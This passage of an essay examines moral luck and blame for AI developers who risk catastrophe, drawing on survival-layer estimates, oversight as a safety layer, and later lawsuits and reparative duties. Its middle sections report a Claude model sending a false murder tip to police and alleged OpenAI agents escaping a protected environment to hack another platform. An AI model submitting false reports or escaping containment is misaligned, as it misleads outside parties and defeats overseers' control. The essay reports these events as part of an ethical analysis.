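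Karnofsky stressed that he wasn't telling anyone to relax. If things could go many different ways, even small improvements are worth making. He compared poor safety measures to a bed net full of holes, which may still prevent malaria. The comparison also helps in thinking about blame. Parents who put a child to bed under a torn net have done more than parents who use no net. But if they could easily have mended it, they aren't excused because the child stayed healthy. Karnofsky expected even the best AI companies to employ many incompetent or reckless people, so many people would deserve blame even in his hopeful scenario.

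### Surviving by skill or by accident

Cappelen and colleagues describe four main ways in which humanity could survive AI:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals give it no reason to destroy us.
- Oversight: some powerful AIs do have such goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

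They treat these as four layers of protection and estimate how likely each is to work if the earlier ones have failed. They compare this to tossing up to four coins, where a single head saves us. If all four coins are fair, the chance of four tails is 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. They count near extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as destruction, along with extinction itself, and they consider a period of thousands of years.

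We can also use their numbers to work out what survivors would probably owe their survival to. The table shows the results for three of the imaginary forecasters in their paper, with rounded figures.

| | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chance that AI destroys humanity | 6% | 22% | 48% |
| If humanity survives, chance that it owes this to: | | | |
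| Technical plateau | 53% | 13% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 27% | 23% | 55% |
| Alignment | 13% | 46% | 26% |
| Oversight | 7% | 18% | 10% |

If the moderate optimist's figures are right, humanity would more likely than not owe its survival to a scientific barrier. Developers would deserve no credit for that survival, because they would have done their best to get past the barrier. They would be like the civilisation whose equipment fails after it decides to gamble.

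Each of the other three ways of surviving could also come about by luck, though they sound more like achievements. Alignment might be so easy that even careless companies manage it. Governments might ban dangerous research only because an accident happened to frighten them in time. Overseers might succeed only because the AIs they faced were clumsy. Cappelen and colleagues mention an extreme case of "incredible good luck", in which powerful AIs keep trying to destroy us and something goes wrong every time. They point out that this becomes less likely the longer it has to continue.

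To decide whether survivors deserve credit, we should ask whether their precautions would have worked in most of the situations they had reason to expect. A company that takes few precautions and then finds that the problem was easy fails this test, even if its mistakes cause no harm.

Skill at preventing accidents can also have unwelcome effects. In a case that Cappelen and colleagues call the Crucial Scenario, safety technology stops a powerful AI from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible has happened, nobody stops the research, and a later system that evades the technology destroys humanity. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that people who work on safety should work harder to use accidents and near-accidents to win support for a ban. This will be hard if near misses tend to make people bolder.

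Vredenburgh, a philosopher who wrote a reply to the paper, objects that a regulator who keeps safety rules loose in the hope of an accident that leads to a ban would be using the accident's victims merely as a means to save others. Regulators who don't intend an accident avoid this objection, but then they can't count on one severe enough to produce a ban yet not severe enough to destroy us. If regulators refuse to use people this way, Vredenburgh concludes, humanity's survival will be "largely left to luck".

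There may also be no single moment when anyone gambles. Vredenburgh borrows Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive risks, such as someone starting a nuclear war, and accumulative ones. In an accumulative risk, AI spreads through connected institutions and gradually weakens them until a shock makes them collapse, much as banks became fragile before a financial crisis. Each new use of AI adds very little danger, so a rule against serious risks may allow every step. Häggström raised the same problem about judging each new model separately.

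Every developer may be able to say truthfully that its latest model changed almost nothing, which makes blame easy to avoid. It seems better to judge a company by its policy of building increasingly powerful models, since its leaders chose that policy.

### A false tip to the police

In July 2026 one of Anthropic's Claude models submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Fortune's October article *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* reported that the tip had been marked as spam. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

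The incident ended harmlessly partly because of luck, though it was nothing like a near miss with extinction. The tip could have wasted detectives' time or brought suspicion on an innocent person. If Anthropic was careless in letting its model reach the website, it was just as careless whether or not anybody believed the tip.

The incident does show that a model could act on the outside world in a way its developer hadn't intended, without the developer noticing for weeks. Anthropic called the impact of such actions minimal in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension was a sensible precaution, though it came after the event.

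A harmless accident can make later conduct more blameworthy, even if it adds nothing to the blame for what came before. Before the incident in July, a developer might have had some excuse for not expecting this particular failure. A company that now gives a similar model the same access, with no better monitoring, knowingly takes that risk.

### A lawsuit before the harm

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and three other non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. Swenson reports that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) gives a false police tip as one example. It also makes the more serious allegation that hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a protected environment in July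 and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI found out only days later.

The groups are asking for an injunction, a court order that can stop conduct before it causes the most harm. A judge could grant one without deciding how guilty anyone was or waiting to see whether humanity survived. An injunction therefore avoids the main weakness of a criminal law such as one against postericide, which can deter people but allows punishment only after they have created the danger.

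The plaintiffs still had to allege a harm less remote than extinction. They argue that the companies are endangering public health and interfering with people's use of property, including computer systems. They also say that the threat has forced them to divert resources from their other work. That diversion is a real cost, like Target's new lock, but only a small part of what makes the gamble objectionable.

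Their evidence about the odds of extinction is weaker than they suggest. They write that the companies put "intolerably high odds" on outcomes that include everyone's death. But they cite Amodei's one-in-four estimate, which covers more than extinction, and comments by Elon Musk that include no probability. They also quote Sam Altman's remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", which is from 2015. Their evidence that the companies can't reliably control their models is stronger, because it comes from things that have already happened.

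The lawsuit also shows that a company's candour can be used against it, since Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs rely heavily on what the companies have said about their own technology. If such warnings help to win lawsuits, company lawyers will advise saying less, and the public will find it harder to learn what developers believe. Legislators could reduce the problem by requiring every developer to publish its estimates, so that honest companies are not at a disadvantage.

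### What lucky survivors would owe

Suppose the companies keep developing advanced AI, the danger is about as great as some of their own staff fear, and nothing terrible happens. The companies might still owe something to the people they put at risk.

In *Reparative Justice*, Kelly argues that people who take part in an injustice can have duties to put things right even if they don't deserve full blame for it. They have these duties if their conduct was faulty and it would be morally better for them to bear the burden than for the victims or people who did nothing wrong to bear it. The duties can include telling the truth, repudiating the wrong, compensating or helping victims, and reforming institutions. People who contributed only a little and meant no harm can also have these duties.

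This approach is useful for AI because we could agree on what the survivors should do without first settling how much blame each deserves. But Kelly is mainly concerned with harm that somebody has suffered, and a successful gamble may have injured no one. If imposing the risk was wrong, the duties that don't depend on injury could still apply.

Disclosure seems the clearest of these. People are entitled to know what risk the developers thought they were taking, what evidence they had, and how close they came to disaster. Otherwise the public may misjudge the danger for decades, as happened with the submarine B-59. Developers therefore need to record their risk estimates before each major decision and know what is happening inside their own companies. Nolan reports Anthropic's warning that it could lose visibility into its own operations as Claude does more of its software engineering.

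Survivors would also have to behave differently. Kelly discusses the philosopher Karl Jaspers's lectures to German students after the Second World War, in which he presented responsibility as a task to take on for the sake of Germany's future. A company that apologised for a reckless gamble and then took another for the same reasons would not have taken on that task.

With AI, it may be hard to say when the gamble is over. Cappelen and colleagues argue that whenever AI systems seem safe, developers will be tempted to make more powerful ones, which may not be safe. If so, everyone may never be able to agree that humanity has got away with it. The duties to disclose and to change would then apply after each lucky escape, including the small ones that have already happened.

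Repair is more doubtful, since it is unclear what there would be to repair. But we would object if Williams's trustee kept what he won with the children's money, and people whose lives AI development put at risk might similarly have a claim to some of the profits. It would be hard to say how much, because part of the profit would come from useful work and most people might already have benefited from the technology.

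The case is stronger for making developers pay for the precautions they have forced other people to take, such as monitoring AI systems and securing computers against those systems. Other people bear these costs even if the disaster never comes. On Kelly's reasoning, if the gamble was wrong, the people who chose to take the risk should bear them instead.
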